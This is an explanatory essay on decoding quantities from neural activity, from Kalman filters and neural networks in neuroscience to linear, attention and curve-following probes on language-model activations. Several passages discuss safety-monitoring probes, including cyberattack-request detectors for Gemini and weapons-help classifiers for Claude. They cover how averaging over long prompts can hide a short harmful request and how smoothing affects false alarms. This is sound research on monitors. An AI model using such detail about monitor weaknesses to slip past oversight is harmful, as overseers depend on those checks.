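If the estimate of a hand's position is 10 cm with a variance of 3, and the hand is moving at 2 cm per time bin, the prediction for the next bin is 12 cm. The motion noise adds a variance of q = 1, so the prediction's variance is 4. If the measurement noise has a variance of r = 12, the gain is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. A new measurement of 20 cm then moves the estimate a quarter of the way from 12 to 20, to 14 cm, and the variance returns to 3. With a noisier measurement, r = 36, the gain would be 0.1 and the estimate 12.8 cm. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) describes the gain as one way to express how much trust an observation deserves.

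For movement decoding, m becomes a list of the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, the measurement becomes a list of firing rates, and K becomes a matrix. Glaser and colleagues include all three movement variables even when they want only one, because this improves the prediction. They also add a parameter that scales the variance q to tune how closely the filter follows new activity.

The filter lags when the quantity jumps. Its variance describes the noise assumed in the filter's model, so it doesn't increase even when several measurements in a row are far from the predictions. In the example, v is 3 after the correction whether the measurement was 12 cm or 200 cm, because the formula for v doesn't include z.

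### Feedforward and recurrent networks

A feedforward network passes the activity through one or more layers of hidden units before it produces an estimate:

hidden = φ(W₁x + b₁), estimate = w₂ · hidden + b₂

The function φ is nonlinear and often replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two steps would be equivalent to a single linear decoder. With enough hidden units, the network can approximate almost any smooth relation. For example, it can learn that a quantity is high when exactly one of two units is active, which no weighted sum of the two can express.

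A recurrent network processes the time bins in order. Its hidden units receive the new activity and their own previous values, so they can accumulate evidence. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds learned gates that control how much of the old values it keeps.

Because of this flexibility, a network can fit noise in the training data, and its success is harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* describes the problem of interpretation in language models, where a multilayer probe can compute the target itself, which makes it harder to tell what information was in the activations and what the probe added.

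### The comparison on three brain areas

Glaser and colleagues tested eleven methods on recordings from three brain areas. The methods included all of those above except ridge regression, plus an ensemble that combined most of the others. In two of the recordings, monkeys moved a handle that controlled a cursor, and the decoders estimated the velocity. In the third, the decoders estimated the position of the foraging rats.

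| Brain area | Quantity | Neurons | Minutes recorded | R², Wiener filter | R², LSTM | R², naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | velocity | 164 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Somatosensory cortex | velocity | 52 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Hippocampus | position | 46 | 75 | 0.35 | 0.62 | just below the networks |

Each R² is an average over ten folds. In each fold, the researchers trained the decoders on 80% of the recording, used another 10% as a validation set to choose settings such as the number of hidden units, and tested on the remaining 10%. The validation and test sets were continuous stretches of time, which kept most near-copies of the test data out of the training set.

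The LSTM explained 42% to 45% of the variance that the Wiener filter left unexplained. The feedforward network did almost as well in all three areas. It used the same window of activity, so most of the advantage probably came from the nonlinear relation rather than the LSTM's memory. The ensemble added a small but reliable improvement. The Kalman and Wiener filters were among the weakest methods, even though the Kalman filter includes an assumption about smooth movement.

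Naive Bayes did well only at decoding position. It suits place cells because each has a clear tuning curve over the floor of the enclosure. Motor neurons respond to many aspects of a movement at once and share much of their variation, which may be why its independence assumption worked so badly for velocity, although the comparison did not test this.

The networks needed less training data than many people expect. With two minutes of data for the two cortical areas and fifteen minutes for the hippocampus, the feedforward network and the LSTM predicted better than both the Wiener and the Kalman filter. With half as much data, the Kalman filter sometimes matched the networks, but the Wiener filter was still clearly worse. With only ten neurons, the networks were still best in the cortical areas, and no method predicted well in the hippocampus. Glaser and colleagues point out that their networks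 had only about 100,000 parameters, and that simple tasks probably confine the activity to a few dimensions. They expect linear methods to compare better where noise is much higher, as in brain scans.

A single linear decoder may also fail because it has to cover too many different tasks. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity*, recorded from the motor cortex and 16 arm and hand muscles of two monkeys as they grasped objects, took food and walked along perches. They reduced the cortical activity to 12 dimensions, sorted it into clusters and fitted a separate Wiener filter to each cluster to predict muscle activity. With two clusters, this method was more accurate than one linear decoder for all tasks, and with ten to twelve it was more accurate than a single LSTM. The relation between cortical and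 muscle activity was roughly linear within a task but differed between tasks. If activity follows a known curve, decoders can also use that curve directly.

A decoder that scores better on recorded data doesn't always work better in use. *Activities of daily living with bionic arm improved by combination training* (Paskett, Brinton and colleagues, 2021) compared a modified Kalman filter, a feedforward network and a convolutional network for controlling a prosthetic arm from the electrical signals of forearm muscles. People used the arm to move eggs, close zips, pour and fold, and generally performed similarly with all three decoders. A person can see the arm drift and correct for it, but a language model normally has no access to a probe's reading, so nothing comparable would make up for a poor probe.

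### Whether networks also win in language models

The ranking often reverses in the little evidence available. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct. Each probe had 600 training and 400 test examples per subject. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the models, for probes that read the activations after the model had answered.

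| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Linear probes also did better on activations from before the answer. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0 or 1 and was wrong 45% of the time would have an error of 0.45, so the networks must have been extremely overconfident. Kale attributes this to overfitting, which is consistent with the parameter counts. After PCA, the activations had 128 entries, so a linear probe has 129 parameters, while a network with 100 hidden units would have about 13,000, far more than the number of training examples.

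Data size cannot be the whole explanation, because networks still beat the Wiener filter on one minute of the monkey recordings, which contains just 1,200 heavily overlapping time bins. The labels also differ, since velocity is a precise number at every moment and correctness is labelled 1 or 0. Even if a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, each label records only a success or a failure, and a flexible probe can memorise those outcomes. Glaser and colleagues also tuned their networks carefully against overfitting, while Kale reports no tuning for particular architectures.

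Kale's comparison covers calibration but not AUROC, so the networks might still have ranked the answers reasonably well. The result supports using linear probes to get usable probabilities from a few hundred labels, but it gives little evidence about which probe extracts the most information.

Kale also found that the best linear probe depends on the target. When the target was a graded probability from another probe instead of a yes-or-no label, ridge regression beat logistic regression in all three subjects. For factual recall, the error was 0.121 with ridge regression and 0.183 with logistic regression.

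The other part of the explanation is probably how the model represents the quantity. If a weighted sum can already recover it, a neural network can add little. *World Properties without World Models* recounts that Gurnee and Tegmark found little benefit from nonlinear decoders when they decoded the locations of places and the dates of events from language models. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) got higher accuracy from nonlinear probes for directions and angles, but accuracy rose and fell across the layers in the same way as with linear probes, so its conclusions about where the model represents them did not change.

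Glaser and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing a simple decoder with a well-tuned, more powerful one. If the powerful decoder does much better on held-out data, the simple one fails to capture part of how the activity encodes the quantity. Few probing papers on language models include this comparison with enough data and tuning to give the powerful decoder a fair test.

### Where attention-based probes win

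Language models also pose a problem that a fixed window of neural activity does not: the relevant token could be anywhere in a long text. An attention probe learns where to look. It gives token j a value v · xⱼ and a weight aⱼ, then adds up the weighted values:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

The vectors q and v are learned. The weights depend on the activations, so the whole rule is nonlinear even though each part is a weighted sum.

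Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used such probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The task was to predict, from only part of that reasoning, which of four options the model would finally choose. The attention probe succeeded, while linear probes did little better than guessing at every layer and position. Boppana and colleagues explain that a single token is unlikely to carry the answer at every point in a long chain of reasoning. The linear probe read one token at a time, whereas the attention probe could use all the tokens so far. The gap therefore mostly shows the value of finding the right tokens, and doesn't show that the model represents the answer nonlinearly, such as along a curve.

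The probes that Kramár and colleagues built to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini show the same problem at a larger scale. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code. The last column below is an error rate over all their test sets that weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
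|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Averaging token scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. If 100 tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Ordinary attention had the same problem until its training included long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. Using the highest-scoring ten-token window solved most of the problem even when training used only short prompts.

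These attention probes also pass each activation through a small network first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Chance in training doesn't explain the advantage, though. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and a typical run of the best design had less than half the error of a typical run of the linear average. Picking the best run of a design usually brought only a small gain.

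A linear probe can still perform very well when it has rich inputs and a suitable training objective. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained one on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges with people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a separate fine-tuned language model. It used about a quarter of the available training data, and adding more did not improve it.

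### Smoothing a reading over tokens

Readings from single tokens jump around. The simplest remedy is to average the last M readings. Another is the exponential moving average, which moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reading z:

new average = old average + α(z − old average)

This average is a Kalman filter with a constant gain that predicts no change from one token to the next. The variances in the earlier numerical example correspond to α = 0.25. If the true value jumps from 0 to 1, the average reaches 0.68 after four tokens and 0.90 after eight. A smaller α removes more noise but adds more delay. Paskett and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the prosthetic arm, where smoothing made users more accurate but generally slower. Their filter smoothed small changes heavily and large ones hardly at all, which limits the delay for big movements.

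The best evidence for smoothing probe scores comes from Cunningham and colleagues. During training, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not make a whole exchange look harmful. They also used a loss that gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. When running the trained probe, they switched to an exponential moving average because it stores only one number between tokens.

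Kramár and colleagues got worse results when they trained a probe on plain averages, then applied a moving average with α = 0.5 and took its highest value. This raised false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. With α = 0.5, the last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so a short run of high scores is enough for an alarm, and a prompt with 900,000 tokens has many places where such a run can occur. Under the assumptions of the Kalman filter, 0.5 would be the right gain only if the variance of the quantity's change per token were half the variance of the noise, and a harmful intention is unlikely to change that fast.

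*Thought calibration* (2025) averages the activations within each step of a model's reasoning because they vary so much between individual tokens. It then applies linear probes to these averages and smooths the resulting probabilities by averaging them over ten steps.

More elaborate filters have been applied to confidence scores that do not come from probes. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) compares filters on the confidence of a model's output tokens. An average over 2,048 tokens keeps only the slowest drift, while a 256-token window with tapered edges also captures dips a few hundred tokens long. *Temporalizing Confidence* (2025) proposes a rule that lets confidence in a reasoning step exceed the lowest earlier value by only a small margin. This is a strong assumption, since a model that finds and fixes its own mistake has good reason to become more confident. *CUSUM-Shaped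 Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) computes a running statistic from successive windows of tokens and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold.

No published work appears to apply a full Kalman filter, with an explicit model of how the quantity changes, to a probe's token-by-token readings. Related papers use Kalman filters for other purposes. *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (2026) smooths a ratio that guides a model's training, and *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) builds the filter into the model's architecture. *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry* (2026) sets out equations for correcting activations as tokens arrive, rather than for reading a quantity from them. The closest work is *HD-NDEs* (2025), which fits differential equations to the path that activations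 follow from token to token, but uses that path to detect false statements and doesn't track a quantity.

A Kalman filter would suit quantities that change predictably, such as the character count in a line of text, better than it would suit confidence. The character count follows an almost perfect rule, since each token adds its own length, but confidence has no such rule and may jump when a model detects an error. Probe errors also differ from the noise in spike counts. Averaging spike counts over separate time bins reduces the noise because each bin contains a good deal of fresh randomness. A transformer computes each activation from all the tokens so far, so if a probe misreads a passage because of its topic or style, it will probably misread the next token in the same way. Averaging would not remove such an error, and a Kalman filter that treated the readings as independent would underestimate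 the variance.

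## Decoders that follow the curve

A circle is a hard case for a linear decoder. Suppose two units hold the cosine and the sine of a heading θ without any noise, and all headings from −180° to 180° are equally common. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is 2 sin θ, in radians. The cosine gets no weight, because it is the same for a heading to the left and the matching heading to the right. The fit is poor:

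R² = explained variance / total variance = 2 / (π²/3) = 0.61

The arctangent of the two numbers recovers the heading exactly.

| True heading | Cosine | Sine | Best linear readout | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | 0 | −1 | −115° | −90° |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 57° | 30° |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 115° | 90° |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 | 57° | 150° |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0° | 180° |

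The linear readout gives the same output for 30° and 150°, and it decodes 180° as 0°. More data would not help, because any weighted sum of a cosine and a sine rises over half the circle and falls over the other half. The usual remedy is to train two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and take the arctangent of their outputs. This works because the cosine and sine, unlike the angle, are each exactly linear in the activity.

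The arctangent also doesn't depend on the overall level of activity. If both units double their response, it returns the same heading, while the linear readout doubles.

### When a straight readout is enough

If the same animal only faces between −90° and 90°, the sine of its heading rises across the whole range, and the best linear readout reaches an R² of 0.99. A linear decoder can also work on a curve that winds a great deal, as long as the curve climbs steadily in some direction. On a helix, for example, the height along the axis gives the value.

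The winding can still improve the reading. For example, suppose a helix for years turns once a decade with a radius of 1, climbs by 0.1 per year, and has noise of 0.1 in every dimension. Reading the year from the height alone gives a typical error of one year. But the point also moves 0.63 around the turn each year, so a decoder that picks the nearest point on the curve has a typical error of about 0.16 years. It makes a large error only if it picks a point on the wrong turn, which is unlikely because the distance between turns is ten times the noise.

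A linear decoder can even do better when the curve bends through more dimensions. Adding cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ to the two original units improves the best linear readout of a full circle from 0.61 to 0.83, and using ten frequencies raises it to 0.94. Most of the remaining error lies near 180°, where the label jumps to −180° although the heading barely changes. In real head-direction cells the higher frequencies are weak, so noise would cancel some of this gain.

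Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, give a more general theory. They ask how many neurons a linear readout needs to return the right value, within a fixed tolerance, when the activity for each value forms a cloud instead of a single point. If the activity for each value is a single point, the points are unrelated, and no error is allowed, the readout needs as many neurons as there are values. A looser tolerance lowers the number. Clouds that are wider or extend in more dimensions raise it, so curvature is not the only reason a linear readout may fail. When macaques looked at objects on varied backgrounds, the number needed to read an object's size or position was lower in visual area V4 than in the raw pixels, and lower still in the inferior temporal cortex.

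### Fitting a curve without labels

In 2019, neuroscientists introduced a decoder that follows the curve directly, called spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding, or SPUD. A spline is a flexible curve that passes through a few anchor points. The method has five steps:

1. Reduce the dimensions. An algorithm called Isomap links each moment's activity to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two moments along these links. It then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that those distances change as little as possible.
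2. Fit a curve. The algorithm joins a few anchor points in order and moves them until the data lie close to the curve, with a penalty for making the curve too long. The researcher has to know whether the curve should be closed, like a ring, or open, and can check for a hole in the data first.
3. Assign coordinates. Each position on the curve gets a number, its distance along the curve from an arbitrary start.
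4. Read a new point. The decoder finds the nearest position on the curve and returns its coordinate. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, this is also the most likely value.
5. Fix the origin and the direction. Activity alone cannot reveal which point on a ring means north or which way round is clockwise, so this step needs some true values.

In the earlier example of three units with bell-shaped tuning, straight segments joining the points for 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 have lengths of 6.1, 6.3, 6.3 and 6.1. If we label the ends 20 and 80, distance along the curve assigns the five points the values 20, 34.9, 50, 65.1 and 80. The errors at 35 and 65 are 0.1, compared with 3 under the earlier linear rule.

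This works because equal changes in the quantity cover nearly equal lengths of the curve. That is roughly true of head direction as well, but it need not be true of other quantities. If the curve for a model's confidence covered as much length between 0.90 and 0.99 as between 0.50 and 0.90, the raw coordinate would put confidence levels in the right order but with the wrong spacing. Using labelled examples to map each coordinate to a value can correct this, but the decoder then needs labels.

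The decoder can be even simpler when the ring is nearly round. Duszkiewicz and colleagues decoded head direction in mice as the angle of each point around the centre of the Isomap ring.

### Reading time in a film from the mouse cortex

Xia, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity*, used SPUD to estimate which moment of a film a mouse was watching. They showed awake mice the same 30-second clip 30 times in each weekly session for five to seven weeks, and imaged 49 to 353 neurons in each of ten patches of the primary visual cortex. A typical neuron was active in a few short episodes, at nearly the same moments of the film every week. The strength of these episodes changed from week to week, and a single neuron's episodes changed in different ways.

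The researchers first removed noise that the neurons did not share, then applied Isomap. The activity formed a ring because the clip restarted as soon as it ended. They fitted a curve to 80% of the time points and used it to decode the rest. The decoded time closely followed the true time, with less error than linear decoders, and accuracy generally improved with more neurons. A ring puts linear decoders at a particular disadvantage, so the difference might have been smaller for a clip that did not loop.

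When Xia and colleagues fitted the curve to half of the first week's trials, errors were not significantly larger in later weeks than in the first week's remaining trials. In eight of the ten patches, most of the variation between weeks and between trials was at right angles to the curve, so it did not affect a nearest-point decoder. Much of this variation came from changes in overall activity, which moved points towards or away from the centre of the ring. The other two patches had no clear ring and were among those with the fewest neurons.

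The evaluation somewhat favoured the decoder. Xia and colleagues chose the origin and direction that gave the lowest error on the test points. This helped only a little, because it set just one shift and one flip for thousands of points. Splitting time points at random matters more, because it puts close neighbours of the test points into the training set. The noise removal and the Isomap step also used trials from all the weeks, so the experiment does not show that a decoder built only from first-week data would still work in the sixth week.

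It's also unclear whether these neurons represent time. Each moment of the film has its own picture, so neurons that respond only to pictures would trace the same ring.

Step 1 is the main obstacle to using SPUD on a language model. Head-direction cells in the thalamus carry little information besides heading, so the largest pattern in their activity is the ring, but a residual stream carries information about grammar, topic, position and much else. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2 small but for almost none of what the model needs to predict the next token. Pushing activations along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output less than pushing them equally far in random directions.

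Isomap could therefore lose the quantity of interest, just as PCA can. Averaging the activations for each value first, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, avoids this problem but requires labels. For confidence or risk, a researcher would need at least rough labels to find the curve.

### One linear probe for each value

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, introduced a supervised alternative called linear field probing. An ordinary probe has one set of weights. A linear field probe has a set of weights Ψ(s) for each value s of the quantity, and these weights change smoothly with s:

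score for value s = x · Ψ(s)

The decoder scores each trained value for an activation x and picks the value with the highest score. It can also turn the scores into probabilities and use them to take a weighted average of the values, which gives readings between the trained values.

Scoring every candidate heading and choosing the one with the highest score solves the circle problem. Each heading s gets the weights (cos s, sin s). For a true heading of 150°, the score is −0.5 at 30°, 0.87 at 120°, 1 at 150° and 0.87 at 180°, so it peaks at the true heading. Each score is a weighted sum, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step.

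A field probe can read a whole function as well as a single number. For example, the function might give how plausible each possible value is to the model. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the weight vectors fully determines which functions the probe can represent. If the weights form a flat circle, every possible reading has one broad peak, so the probe could not represent a belief that the heading is either north or south but certainly not east. Representing two separate peaks requires weights that curve through more dimensions.

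### The inferred mean in Llama-3.2

The most complete test on a language model is in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432,..." for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its predictions at each comma form a probability distribution over the next number. The researchers compared this directly with the distribution they had drawn from, and after about 100 numbers the two matched closely.

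Sarfati and colleagues then recorded the activations at the commas. In one set of lists they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. In another they kept the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. The activations from each set traced a smooth, clearly curved path, and the two paths were roughly perpendicular. Other models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families had similar curves.

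The researchers trained a field probe at each layer to tell apart nine means spaced 50 apart. It was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. The task is easier than it sounds because the average of 500 numbers in a list typically lies within about 5 of the true mean, so an early layer that averaged the numbers it had seen could separate most of the lists. The accuracy also doesn't show how precisely the probe could read a mean between the trained values.

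Neighbouring means had similar weight vectors, and the similarity changed smoothly with distance. Sarfati and colleagues report estimating the weights for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training a new probe. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), an independent reproduction, confirmed most of the study but got much poorer estimates of these intermediate weights, even with the original code. In the original study, the weight vectors spread over more dimensions from layer to layer, then over fewer at the last layer. The reproduction found that this drop disappeared with a different optimiser. The shape of a field probe's weights therefore depends partly on the training method and doesn't directly show the shape of the activations.

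Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe at the first layer to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350. It worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve, such as 400 and 450, which they take as a sign of curvature. But the same thing could happen if the means lay on a straight line, because a probe with its threshold at 325 would put both 400 and 450 on the high side. A fair test of curvature would keep the probe's direction and refit its threshold for each new pair.

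The researchers also changed the distribution partway through a list, from a mean of 300 for the first 1,000 numbers to a mean of 700 for the rest. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, while their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Predictions that assumed a single fixed distribution for the whole list would still have a mean of only about 390 after 300 of the new numbers, so the model evidently gives recent numbers more weight. When the distribution switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches.

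During a switch, the activations took a detour off the curve for the mean, through a region that corresponds to a wide spread. A decoder fitted only to settled lists would still return a mean for such a point, since every point has a nearest position on the curve. An overseer could use the distance to that position to tell when the reading is unreliable, which a linear score alone does not allow.

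Mean and spread also interact. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any combination of the two by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread. In the reproduction, this worked near the point where the two curves cross and got worse for more extreme combinations. A decoder for the mean trained only at a standard deviation of 100 may therefore be wrong at 20 or 200. The same could happen to a confidence probe trained only on short questions, if confidence and length interact similarly.

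### Steering along a chord or along the curve

Steering provides better evidence that the curvature affects the model's behaviour. To move a belief from a mean of 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues first tried the usual method of subtracting the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and adding half the difference. This moves the activation along a straight line between two points on the curve, and the halfway point lies off the curve. The predictions shifted towards 500, but their spread grew well beyond 100. When the researchers instead moved activations along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

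The circle of headings is the simplest example of the problem. The point halfway between north and south is the circle's centre, which doesn't correspond to any heading.

Steering with the field probe's weights gave similar results. Steering in a fixed direction, from the weights for 300 to those for 700, widened the spread, while a direction that changed along the field kept it steady, though only for means between about 300 and 500. The reproduction confirmed both the spline and field results. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compare paths through activation space more broadly and test whether paths that respect its geometry keep a model's outputs close to those it would produce naturally.

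### How much curvature matters for reading

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence for curved structure in neural networks as "abundant and undeniable". The steering experiments support this, but someone who only wants to read a quantity may not need a curved decoder.

The best counterexample is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a single linear probe recovered almost perfectly even though the count is represented along a twisting curve. The count doesn't wrap around, so the probe doesn't have to handle a jump from the highest value to the lowest, and it can combine several directions because the curve spans six dimensions. Sarfati and colleagues distinguish the shape of the activations from the directions needed to read them, and stress that a strongly curved set of activations can have a simple linear readout.

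Quemy found that projecting activations onto a fitted manifold can remove information needed for prediction, which is a reason not to trust a fitted curve or surface too much. Quemy used a learned set of coordinates to move each activation to the nearest point on a smooth manifold, just before the step that turns activations into predictions. If activations were noisy versions of points on that manifold, this should have removed noise and might have improved the predictions. Instead, the loss rose by 2.4 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 11 on average. In six models with up to 7 billion parameters, predictions stayed close to normal only when the projection kept 70% to 90% of the dimensions.

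That result concerns replacing an activation. Reading one is much easier, because the model continues with its original activation and the decoder can ignore everything except the quantity it reads. In the middle layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy predicted the model's uncertainty about the next token from six learned coordinates, with an R² of 0.72. For steering, it is better to change only the part of the activation that lies along the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped character counts within six dimensions.

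It is sensible to choose a decoder that fits the shape of the quantity. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) present a way to compare candidate shapes. They found circles, lines and clusters for different features related to time. A decoder for the day of the week or the hour of the day should predict a sine and a cosine, with errors measured the short way round the circle. Confidence and risk presumably have two ends, so a linear probe is a reasonable start.

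Plotting that probe's errors on held-out data against the true values shows whether a curve would help. Errors from noise scatter evenly around zero, apart from the usual pull towards the average, while errors from curvature form a repeatable pattern, such as the three-unit rule's readings of 32 for a true 35 and 68 for a true 65. A pattern like that justifies the extra labels that a spline or a field probe needs. This check requires graded true values, which exist for character counts and elapsed seconds. For confidence, each answer is only right or wrong, so a researcher would first have to group many similar answers and use the share that were correct.

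## Noise and the limit on precision

A decoder that follows the curve exactly still makes errors, because activity varies even when the quantity stays the same. The size of those errors depends on the size of this variation and, often more importantly, on its direction. Neuroscientists have a formula for the smallest error a linear decoder can achieve, and they have used it to study whether reading more neurons always improves precision. Applying the formula to a language model requires deciding what to count as noise.

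### Linear Fisher information

Suppose N units represent a quantity s. When s increases slightly, each unit's average response changes at some rate, which is the slope of its tuning curve. The N slopes form a vector f′. Noise is the deviation from the average responses on a single occasion. Its covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Linear Fisher information combines the slopes and the noise:

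I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

In words, I is the squared change in activity per unit of the quantity, with noisier directions given less weight. If noise is independent across units, I is the sum over units of the squared slope divided by the variance. A unit with a bell-shaped tuning curve therefore contributes nothing at its peak, where the slope is zero, and most on its flanks.

A linear decoder with weights w follows small changes in s correctly on average only if w · f′ = 1. Its mean squared error is then wᵀΣw. Weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′ minimize this error, giving 1/I, where I is the linear Fisher information, so the smallest typical error is 1/√I. Linear Fisher information is an upper bound on what linear decoders can read out, as Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) explain in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*.

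For example, if 100 units have independent noise and each has a slope of 1 and a variance of 4, each contributes 1/4 to I. So I = 25 and the typical error is 1/√25, or 0.20. With 400 such units, I = 100 and the error is 0.10.

### Why shared noise matters more than private noise

Averaging over units reduces noise that is independent in each unit, because some units respond too strongly while others respond too weakly, but it doesn't remove noise that pushes all of them the same way. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) illustrates this with identical neurons whose responses are used to distinguish two stimuli. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared difference between the two average responses, divided by the variance. With independent noise, it is 100 for 100 neurons and 1,000 for 1,000 neurons. With a correlation of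 0.1 between every pair, which is typical of the cortex and the retina, it is only about 9 for 100 neurons and 10 for 1,000.

Shared noise can also be harmless or even helpful. The table shows what happens with two units, each with a variance of 4.

| Slopes | Correlation of the noise | Fisher information | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
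| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.73 |

When both units' responses rise with the quantity, shared noise looks like a change in the quantity. When one rises and the other falls, the decoder subtracts one response from the other, which keeps the signal and cancels much of the noise. In the last row, the second unit doesn't respond to the quantity, but it shares part of the first unit's noise, so the decoder can use it to subtract that part. Moosavi and colleagues show that insensitive neurons can add information to a large population in the same way.

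The worst noise moves all the units together exactly as a real change in the quantity would. Neuroscientists analysed this case in 2014 and named it information-limiting, or differential, correlations. It adds a term to the covariance matrix:

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Here Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, and ε is the variance of the false change, in squared units of the quantity. The decoder's mean squared error becomes

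wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(w · f′)² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

because w · f′ = 1. The choice of weights has no effect on ε. If I₀ is the information the population would have without the extra term, the smallest squared error is 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is its inverse:

I = 1 / (1/I₀ + ε) = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

As the population grows, I₀ can increase without limit, but I never exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.04, the earlier example changes as follows.

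| Units | I₀ | Typical error, independent noise | Typical error, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

This noise is hard to detect in pairs of units because it raises each unit's variance only from 4 to 4.04 and gives each pair a correlation of about 0.01. Yet it halves the information carried by 100 units together.

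*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a reason to expect such noise in the cortex. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so any noise in that input reaches them along with the signal, and adding more cortical neurons can't average it away. The drifting head-direction ring in mice that could neither see nor smell is an extreme example, since recording more of its cells would not have revealed the true heading.

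### Looking for a ceiling in the mouse visual cortex

Researchers still dispute whether real populations come close to such a ceiling. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice that watched faint striped patterns drift in eight directions. The information a linear decoder could use to distinguish directions 45° apart grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise but keeps each neuron's own variability, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

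The saturation formula implies that 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. If I₀ is proportional to the number of neurons N, a plot of 1/I against 1/N should be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. Kafashan and colleagues found nearly perfect lines that met the axis above zero in every session. They estimated by extrapolation that 95% of the information is held by tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in the mouse's primary visual cortex.

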